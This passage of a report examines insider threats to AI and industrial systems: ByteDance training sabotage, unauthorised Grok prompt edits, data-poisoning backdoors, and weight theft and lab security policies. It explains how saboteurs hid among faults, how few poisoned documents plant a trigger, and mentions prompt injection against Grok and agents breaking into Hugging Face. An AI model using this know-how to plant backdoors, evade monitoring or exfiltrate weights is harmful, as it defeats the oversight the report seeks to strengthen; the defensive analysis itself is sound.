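The patent also lets the user set the alarm's sensitivity. The software calculates how likely it is that the strong and weak patterns in the data belong together, and compares the result with the user's threshold. An insider who can change the threshold could set it so low that everything passes, and the system would still appear to be working. A user-set threshold is also hard to reconcile with CERIAS's claim that the method is deterministic, meaning that it detects a forgery with certainty. The later design, with its exact hidden copies, may no longer need a threshold, but the company licenses the patented version.

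The hidden signal needs maintenance after installation because the plant changes. In the toy case, an engineer might add a leak alarm that compares the two flow readings. The difference between them would then matter, and the hidden signal could set off the alarm. Somebody would have to find a new place for the signal, and that person would have a legitimate reason to open the software and an excuse for any odd readings that followed.

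Switching off the method in one place should be difficult to hide because the components check one another. If a sensor stopped marking its data, the receiving component would report a failure. But an administrator who can update every component at once could make them all accept any data, and none would report a failure. Plants can make this harder with the measures that would have helped Eaton against Lu, such as code review and components that install only approved code. They could also keep the checking program in memory that nobody can rewrite remotely, though every repair to the program would then require a visit to the equipment.

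Abdel-Khalik's description of the threat is narrower than the claim about insiders suggests. In a CERIAS seminar in November 2021, he described attackers with privileged access at the human-system interface, where operators watch and control the plant. Covert cognizance works at the opposite end, in the sensors and actuators, so it is well placed to catch someone who uses an operator's or engineer's access to falsify the data passing between the two. It offers no comparable protection against someone who maintains the sensors and their software.

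The early warning in the 2018 proposal also works better against outsiders than insiders. Li and colleagues expected a capable attacker to spend time in the system first, making small changes to learn how the plant responds. Those changes would lack the hidden signal and reveal the attacker before any damage. An engineer who has worked at the plant for ten years already knows how it responds and does not need to make test changes.

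### Genuine data and genuine orders

The method checks whether anyone has altered the data since the software marked them. Like any method that marks data after measurement, it cannot detect a false reading caused by someone warming the thermometer. A hidden copy in another component would contain the same wrong value, since both values came from the same thermometer.

A malicious command from an authorised operator passes the check for a similar reason. The controller marks it like any other command, and the pump confirms that it arrived unaltered.

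Covert cognizance would probably have kept Boden's false commands out of the Maroochy pumping stations. His controller could imitate a station's identification number, but it would not have had the random numbers the real equipment shared. Ordinary cryptographic authentication would have done this too, and engineers understand it better. Covert cognizance is most useful where ordinary authentication is missing or already broken. Abdel-Khalik notes that plants typically leave control traffic unencrypted for safety reasons, and some old equipment cannot handle the extra data an authentication code adds to each message. A signal hidden in the existing readings adds no data.

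Covert cognizance would have made no difference to the turbine at Doel 4. The saboteur opened the drain by hand, so there was no command to check, and the only false data came from a sign, which someone had turned round.

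## Sabotage of AI models from inside: ByteDance, 2024, and xAI, 2025

An AI company can lose control of its product without anyone forging a message, because changing how a model behaves is part of the job for the staff who train it or write its instructions. Two companies have said publicly that their own staff misused this power. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for disrupting a research team's training runs. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed unauthorised changes in February and May 2025 for political answers from its chatbot, Grok.

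### The intern at ByteDance

Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University, had been an intern at ByteDance since 2021. In October 2024 rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had planted a virus in the company's AI training system. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with a research project of its commercial technology team (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). The company denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models. According to the rumours, the damage involved more than 8,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI models) and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated".

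An internal notice of 5 November alleged that Tian had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. According to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, ByteDance reported him to his university and to two business ethics associations. It then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages. TechNode reports that the company also sought 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

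The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cites a report by Bloomberg journalists who had seen the ruling. The court rejected the 8 million claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still open in mid-October 2026.

Nobody has published the ruling, so it is unclear why the court awarded ByteDance much less than it wanted. The loss may have been hard to prove. A company can add up the computing time that failed runs used, but some of those runs would have failed without sabotage.

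### Two versions of the sabotage

Tian gave his side in a podcast in October 2026, days after news that investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, compares his account with the others. Tian admitted he had stopped or frozen another intern's programs about five times in about ten days. He said this intern had been shutting down colleagues' work and managers had done nothing about it. He denied that he was short of computing power or had touched anyone else's experiments.

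Within 13 hours, a group of former colleagues published a much longer and more serious list of allegations. They say the sabotage lasted from March to late July and affected two projects, including a large effort to build a video generator called Goku. They also allege that Tian altered software shared across the training machines and disguised the damage as random faults.

ByteDance's notice falls between the two versions. It describes about two months of code tampering, which goes beyond stopping one colleague's programs five times. The former colleagues' claims deserve some weight, because 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) found that two of the three signatories it checked were joint first authors of the Goku project. But they have a grievance, and no court is known to have accepted their allegations. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the document when the article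 appeared.

The document's account of the investigation is the most useful part for other companies. According to the document, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the training around the clock at the worst point. Tian belonged to the group chat where they discussed the faults, attended some of the meetings, and allegedly adapted his code to whatever they were checking. On 30 July a team member noticed strange code on one machine, and login records showed that only its owner and Tian had logged in. Tian said he had been studying the code. The next day a colleague found suspicious programs in his personal folder, and the team compared them with months of unexplained faults.

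If this is accurate, the team kept the saboteur informed for months because nobody considered sabotage. A company can reduce this risk by having someone outside the team keep the login records and check them whenever faults persist, without reporting to the group chat.

### Why a sabotaged training run looks normal

Large training runs are often interrupted without any sabotage. 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026) cites Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

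If faults rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 1,000 would have one about every two days. Goku started with roughly as many GPUs as Tian's own project, which used a thousand or more. According to the former colleagues, Goku's training at first stopped every day or two, so the team would have had no reason to think the first interruptions unusual.

Counting faults is a slow way to find a saboteur. Suppose a cluster normally has 3.5 interruptions a week and somebody causes one more. After 14 weeks:

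- innocent interruptions: 3.5 × 14 = 49 on average
- ordinary random variation: √49 = 7 in either direction
- interruptions caused by the saboteur: 14

The excess is only then twice the ordinary variation, which is about the minimum a statistician would accept as evidence. Goku's faults eventually became far more frequent, and the former colleagues say it could barely run for two or three hours at a time. Even then the faults could have had innocent causes, because the company was adding GPUs to the project and had brought in another team to work on its stability. The staff at Maroochy had similarly blamed the installation of their new equipment.

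A training run that finishes but produces a disappointing model is even harder to diagnose, because nobody knows beforehand how good a new model should be, whereas an engineer can look up how much water a pump should deliver. The researchers may have chosen a poor design, bad data or the wrong settings, and they usually change several of these between attempts.

The former colleagues say they missed an early clue of this kind. In March 2024, researchers on the smaller of the two projects couldn't get good results with their copy of a publicly available model used as a component. They downloaded a fresh copy, the problem went away, and they carried on without finding out what had been wrong with the old one.

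### What one employee could change at xAI

In February 2025 users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, its standing instructions, telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had thought it would help and, having come from OpenAI, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

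On that account, the employee was careless rather than hostile, and xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. Babuschkin concluded that the system was "working as it should". Users could catch the change because xAI let them see the instructions, but one person had been able to change a public chatbot's answers alone.

The second change came in the early hours of 14 May. Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog and one about a baseball player. In its statement, which IT-Online quotes, xAI said an unauthorised modification had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had violated its policies.

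Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI already had a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it. xAI did not say who made the change or how they avoided review. Grok told some users that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* cautions that a chatbot is not a reliable source on its own instructions.

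A day later Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this may have been a side effect of the altered instructions, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream accounts in general. xAI did not say whether the remarks were connected to the prompt change. If they were, even the person who made the change may not have foreseen all its effects.

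Outsiders can't verify xAI's explanation of either episode. Both changes suited opinions that Musk had expressed in public, and The Decoder doubts that this was coincidence. Babuschkin said that Musk had no part in the February change. Who was behind the changes affects the choice of defence, because a colleague's review can stop a lone employee but is unlikely to stop an order from the owner. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders see changes made by either.

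### Whether xAI kept its promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompts without review and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night.

xAI has largely kept the first promise. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly published the full system prompts for several Grok products. Of the seven other companies it assessed, only Anthropic published any, and those covered its website and mobile apps but not the service it sells to developers.

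The published record had a serious gap in July 2025, however. After Grok posted antisemitic comments, xAI partly blamed a line in the prompt telling it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The software developer Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the history of published prompts. xAI was posting the text by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new version automatically when it went into use. A gap like this could also hide an unauthorised change, because outsiders would be reading a version that Grok no longer used.

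There is little evidence about the other two promises. xAI did not specify the new checks, and a company's claim that it has a monitoring team doesn't show how quickly the team reacts.

A model's answers also depend on more than its instructions. In April 2025 Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation even though, according to xAI, the prompt had not changed. The Decoder infers that xAI may have adjusted the model in another way, such as further training. Outsiders can also influence the answers. In August 2026 users of X got Grok to repeat false accusations against Musk by putting them in their profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*.

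### What a signature on a model proves

A company can digitally sign a model before releasing it. A program first computes a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes completely if a single number in the model changes. The company then uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

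This protects users from a copy that somebody altered after release, but it doesn't reveal what happened during training. If an employee tampered with the data in March and the company signed the finished model in July, the signature would be genuine and every check would succeed. Covert cognizance has the same limitation with a hostile operator's commands.

Fingerprints are still useful inside a company. If the researchers at ByteDance had compared their copy of the public component with the publisher's fingerprint, they would have found any alteration before their first run. The former colleagues also allege that Tian offered them a free model from elsewhere to test, supposedly the image generator he was training. A record linking each model's fingerprint to the run that produced it would have shown whether this was true, provided that someone other than Tian kept the record.

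### A small amount of tampered data

Someone who can add to a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack this way because they learn from more of it.

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of tampered documents needed to plant a backdoor in a language model stayed nearly the same as the training data grew (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of different sizes on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share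 of text that had to be tampered with was about 43 times smaller. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task.

The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, so it is an extrapolation to conclude that the commercial models are equally vulnerable. But a company can no longer assume that a vast dataset will make a few bad documents harmless.

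Reading everything isn't possible either. If each document has about 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset in the study contained 260 million documents. One person reading a document a minute, without sleep, would need almost 500 years.

Testing the finished model has a similar problem. If 1 in a million ordinary questions happens to contain the cue, a test with 10,000 random questions has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Whoever planted the behaviour can choose a much rarer cue.

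### Records of data and code

A company can't inspect everything, so it needs a record of where each part of a model came from. For every training document, the record would give the source, the date, the person or program that added it, and a fingerprint. Most of the data will have arrived automatically in bulk from a few sources, and staff add little enough by hand that a second person can realistically review it. The company can't use the record to spot a bad document from a respectable source, but if an employee turns out to be hostile, it can find everything that person added and retrain the model without it.

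An independent system can also check software before each run by comparing the programs on every machine with an approved list of fingerprints. If the allegations about ByteDance are right, this check could have exposed the altered software at the next run, whereas the team found it by luck after months of faults. The checking system has to run where the people being checked cannot reach it, or they could alter the list along with the software.

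### Running the training again

A separate team can repeat part of the training and see whether it gets the same model. This is difficult because computers round their numbers, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Thousands of GPUs finish their work in a slightly different order each time, so two runs gradually diverge even if nobody has tampered with them. Engineers can force a fixed order and record every random choice, which slows training somewhat but makes an exact match a fair test.

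Repeating a whole run would double the bill, but a company can repeat a sample. Take a run of 54 days, as long as Meta's, and save the state of the model about every 78 minutes, which divides the run into 1,000 segments. A second team starts from the saved state at the beginning of a segment, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved state. Repeating 50 segments takes 5 per cent of the original computing time, or 2.7 days. The chance of catching the interference depends on how many segments it affected:

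- one segment: 5 per cent
- 60 segments: 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent

The second team should choose the segments at random after the run, for the same reason that a nuclear plant should draw its pairs of workers shortly before a shift. The team also needs freshly installed machines, because if somebody has altered the software that the whole cluster shares, a rerun on the same cluster will repeat the sabotage and match the original run.

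Rerunning the training does not detect tampered data, because the second team would train on the same bad documents and get the same bad model. So reruns have to be combined with records of where the data came from.

### Review that nobody can skip

xAI already had a review process in May 2025, and an employee got round it. As at Eaton, a rule to ask a colleague first depends on people obeying it. The company can instead configure the system that runs the chatbot to accept only instructions that a second person has approved. The same system can publish each approved version automatically, which would also close the gap that Willison found.

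A colleague can read a one-line change to a prompt in minutes, so this is one of the easiest places to apply two-person control. The company needs somebody on call at night, because a harmful answer can require an urgent correction. Changes to the approval system itself should also require two people.

Training code changes far more often than a prompt does, and researchers test many ideas that never reach a product. Requiring approval for every experiment would slow them down, and they would soon approve each other's changes without reading them. A company can let researchers work freely on their own copies and require approval only for changes to shared software and data, and for runs whose results will reach the public. At ByteDance, this might not have protected the research team's experiments, but it could have protected the shared software they relied on.

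### Tests by people outside the team

Users discovered both changes at xAI. They had no manager at the company to worry about and no reason to assume that a strange answer was a technical fault. An AI company can get some of the same benefit from a team that reports to a different manager and asks the live model a fixed set of ordinary questions every hour. A chatbot that answered questions about dogs and baseball with South African politics would fail this test almost at once. The testers should keep some of their questions secret from the developers and replace those questions when a tester leaves.

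They should also fetch the model themselves from the system that serves the public and check its fingerprint, so that a developer can't give them a different model. Asking the model questions every hour works well against changes that affect many answers, as both changes at xAI did. The records of who supplied the data offer a better chance of finding a backdoor triggered by a rare cue, but using them means trusting whoever keeps them.

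## Protecting model weights from staff: Google, OpenAI and the laboratories' rules

An employee who copies a model's weights can run the model, or let others run it, without the company's safeguards. Two recent US prosecutions of AI company staff concern secrets other than weights, but both men had the ordinary access of an engineer in good standing, as someone stealing weights probably would.

### Ding's thousand files

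Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the computers that train its AI models. According to the 2025 indictment, summarised in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A rival with these files would have known a good deal about how to build the machines that train Google's models, though it would not have had the models themselves.

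Ding meanwhile discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to trial evidence reported in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

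Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also said an intern used Ding's Google badge several times while Ding was in China, to make it seem that he was at the office. Door records had helped investigators place Rhyne at his company's headquarters, but Google's would have placed Ding in the wrong country, because they don't show who used a badge.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1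 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, because he thought the standard range of zero to six months was too light. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, and he is appealing.

His lawyers argued at the trial that many Google employees and contractors could read much of the material, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury did not accept this defence, but it may still be a fair criticism of Google's security, because if thousands of people have a reason to open a document, one more person opening it looks normal.

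### The recorder behind the television

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States, had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that OpenAI concluded someone had put it there about two days earlier. The company dismissed Alfozan and contacted the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

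The room had no camera when the recorder appeared. Other cameras had filmed Alfozan nearby, and prosecutors say he was not authorized to enter the room, which only executives and their assistants could book. OpenAI then installed a camera, which, according to the complaint, filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. That day security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar recorder.

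According to the complaint, Alfozan used an internal productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacity, calendars, and where the leadership met outside partners. A Reuters report in The Indian Express adds that he used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If this is true, he could get in minutes what he would otherwise have had to ask several colleagues for, one of whom might have wondered why he wanted to know. OpenAI had a record of the questions, but such a tool also needs to limit each employee to what their job requires, which may be less than they could technically open.

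Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed that prosecutors had charged him under a recording law rather than as a foreign agent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. Pernik also said that Alfozan had booked his one-way flight to Saudi Arabia before the case began. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that, according to prosecutors, a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit him for an AI project. Prosecutors also pointed to electronic devices at his home, which his lawyers said monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box.

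The accusation of spying has weakened since the arrest. In November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that on 24 November the magistrate judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". But a prosecutor told the same hearing that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade secret material on his computer. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence wants a later date.

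After the arrest, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Nobody has contradicted the claim about the weights. But the statement does not cover what executives say in meetings, and file access logs would not show that someone was listening.

### How much code the staff could read

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

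OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. Both accounts can be true, because an engineer could have read a great deal about how OpenAI works without being able to copy a model.

Wide access for staff also helps outsiders, because if every employee can read the code, an intruder needs only one employee's account to read it. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the shared code. They told OpenAI, which says it has since reduced the risk of similar attacks.

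### Fewer people, two approvals and a slow exit

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for protecting its weights, which it still lists among its policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers would get tools that let them work with a model without direct access to the weights. All high-level access would be temporary, and anyone who needed it would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a physical device and get a colleague's approval.

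Temporary access greatly reduces the number of people who can reach the weights at any moment. Suppose 100 engineers have permanent access, but each needs it for only two hours a month. A month has about 730 hours, so opening access only when it is needed would cut the average number from 100 to 100 × 2 ÷ 730, or about 0.3. A hostile engineer can still request access, so the colleague who approves the request has to understand it, as at Doel.

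A company can require two people other than the requester to approve a full copy of the weights, one of them from outside the requester's team. Changes to programs need approval too, because an engineer who can't copy the weights may be able to change a program that can. Anthropic's plan therefore requires code review for everything that runs in production.

The size of the weights helps too. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. If the company limits the data leaving the secure computers to 1 megabyte a second:

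- time to send the weights: 2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte/second = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days
- answers to users at 3 kilobytes each: about 330 a second

The limit leaves room for hundreds of users a second, because text takes up far less data than the model that produces it. If those users take up most of the allowance, the theft takes even longer. An insider could shrink the weights by rounding them, with some loss of quality. Even at half a byte per weight, copying them out would take nearly six days, which gives someone else time to notice.

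Anthropic announced early limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 as the first model under the safeguards described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). These limits would not have stopped Ding, because two thousand pages of text come to about 6 megabytes, which could be sent out in six seconds under the example limit. The limit also depends on trusting whoever can raise it, and it does not apply to a disk that someone carries out of the building.

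### Keys that no employee can read

Encryption protects the files on a stolen disk, since they are useless without the key. The company then has to protect the key from its own administrators. It can do this by generating the key inside a hardware security module, a sealed device that, like a plug-in security key, never releases the secret stored in it.

However, a model can't run while its weights are encrypted. Some recent AI chips can keep the weights hidden from the people who run the computers even then:

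1. The chip uses a secret that the manufacturer built into it to prove which software it is running.
2. The security module compares that software with an approved list.
3. If they match, the module sends the chip the key through an encrypted connection.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the computer's administrator cannot read.

An administrator can still switch the computer off, but can't read the model. But anyone who can change the list of approved programs could steal the weights by adding one that writes them to an ordinary file. The company has to put that list under two-person control and trust the chip's manufacturer.

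### Splitting a key between three people

The company also needs a spare copy of the key in case the module breaks. If one person keeps it, that person can decrypt everything. If two people each keep half, the company loses the model when either half goes missing. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir described a method that avoids both problems. The company divides the key among n people so that any k of them can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

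In an example with n = 3 and k = 2, the key is 5. A computer picks a random step, say 3, and adds it to the key once for Ana, twice for Ben and three times for Carla. Totals start again from 0 at 11, as a clock does at 12.

- Ana: 5 + 3 = 8
- Ben: 5 + 3 + 3 = 11, which becomes 0
- Carla: 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 14, which becomes 3

The computer then erases the key and the step. If Ana and Ben meet, they can recover both. Ben's 0 is three places forward from Ana's 8 on this clock, so the step is 3, and one step back from 8 gives the key, 5. Ana and Carla are two steps apart, and Carla's 3 is six places forward from Ana's 8, so they also get a step of 3 and a key of 5. Ben and Carla can do the same.

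On her own, Ana has only the 8. If the step was 0, the key is 8; if it was 1, the key is 7; and so on for all 11 possible steps. Each possible key fits exactly one step, and each step was equally likely, so she learns nothing about the key from her number. With ordinary addition instead of addition on the clock, she would know that the key couldn't be more than 8. A real key has about 77 digits, and the clock is correspondingly large.

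To require three people, the computer uses two random numbers instead of one, so the shares lie on a curve that two points cannot determine. Adding shares reduces the chance that the company loses the key but creates more possible conspiracies. If two shares are enough to recover the key, three holders form three possible pairs and ten form 45.

When Ana leaves, the company can split the same key again with a new step. With a step of 7, Ben's new number is 5 + 14 = 19, which becomes 8. Ana's old 8 and Ben's new 8 would give a step of 0 and the wrong key, 8. Ben and Carla also have to destroy their old numbers, since either one would still reveal the key when combined with Ana's.

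Ana and Ben should combine their numbers inside the replacement module. If they type them into Ben's laptop instead, Ben will have the whole key.

### Harm without a copy

None of this stops an employee from misusing a model whose weights never leave the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that researchers often work with versions that lack the public model's guardrails, and that a malicious insider could use one to carry out a large cyberattack.

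In a milder case at Anthropic, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use the models, and used it for things outside their assigned work. The access remained open for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. An outsider's tip exposed it in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cut off access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Nobody took any weights, but the contractors didn't need them because the key let them use the models.

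### RAND's five levels

AI companies often describe their security with a scale from RAND, a US research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that a company at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
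| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The scale is useful for comparing companies, but SL3 groups the disgruntled employee with a criminal gang, although the employee starts inside the company and the gang outside it. A company could be excellent at keeping gangs out and careless about its staff. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service would belong at SL4 or SL5, because a state can pay, threaten and train the person.

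### Which insiders the companies leave out

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which insiders it does not claim to stop. Its October 2024 policy said that its ASL-3 standard, the security level for its more dangerous models, should protect against theft by internal employees. It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic widened the exclusion in its security standard to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has permanent access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still required protection against office workers who had no way to reach the weights, but no longer against the people who did.

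Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. It was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and thought they were more likely to get one by finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards, than by theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they did not change the risk much. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker because one thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded copy. A company can also repair its defences against a jailbreak, but it can't withdraw published weights.

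Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates its recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own commitments. It recommends that, once AI can do the work of a company's researchers or dramatically speeds up AI progress, even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. This covers the possibility, which outsiders raised about xAI, that a harmful order might come from the top.

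Anthropic writes that it can't commit to these recommendations on its own. At that stage, it plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Such logs are much better than Maroochy's few records, but they will help against a hostile administrator only if the administrator can't edit the logs or the AI's instructions. For less capable models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it had already left sophisticated insiders out of that standard.

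The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to two capability levels, High and Critical. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI should follow Anthropic and specify which attackers it plans to withstand and which it does not. It also suggests a principle that downloading the weights should be very hard even for staff. After the arrest of Alfozan, OpenAI said its security programme covers threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states". This is broader than anything in Anthropic's 2025 policy, but it describes the programme's purpose and does not promise a particular result. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

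In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind listed security levels, the higher of which stop anyone from reaching a raw model alone. The 2025 versions replaced that list with references to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. It doesn't explicitly exclude any group of insiders, but RAND's scale doesn't count insiders until SL3, so the level recommended for a model that could help make a biological weapon does not cover them. Google may well do more than it recommends.

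All these commitments are voluntary. According to Transformer, the Californian law that covers the use of models inside companies requires a developer to publish its approach to the risks but sets no minimum standard for it.

### Speed and its price

Some former staff think the laboratories know how to protect their secrets and choose not to. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". According to Reuters' sources, some employees who took their concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, made a similar complaint in a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with board members after an outsider had broken in and taken details of GPT-4. OpenAI says the intruder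 reached only message channels open to the whole company.

OpenAI answers that it invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions show the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. That is a large commitment for a company racing its competitors, but it came a month after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and after Hacktron got into OpenAI's systems. The timing fits the critics' view that security gets attention after something goes wrong.

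Anthropic argues instead that if a careful company stops to build defences while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence over safety. The argument is strongest for measures that would take years, such as keeping out the most capable states. It is much weaker for requiring a second approval before anyone copies the weights, which delays a few people by a few minutes.

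Protecting ideas causes most of the loss of speed, because researchers work faster when they can read each other's code and results, and few need a private copy of the weights. A company could therefore tightly restrict access to its weights and leave most of its code open to staff, but it would still be exposed to someone like Ding, who took designs.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Rules against sharing information can also stop people from reporting danger. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had all recently written in public about the risks of AI. Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill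 everyone above 10 per cent.

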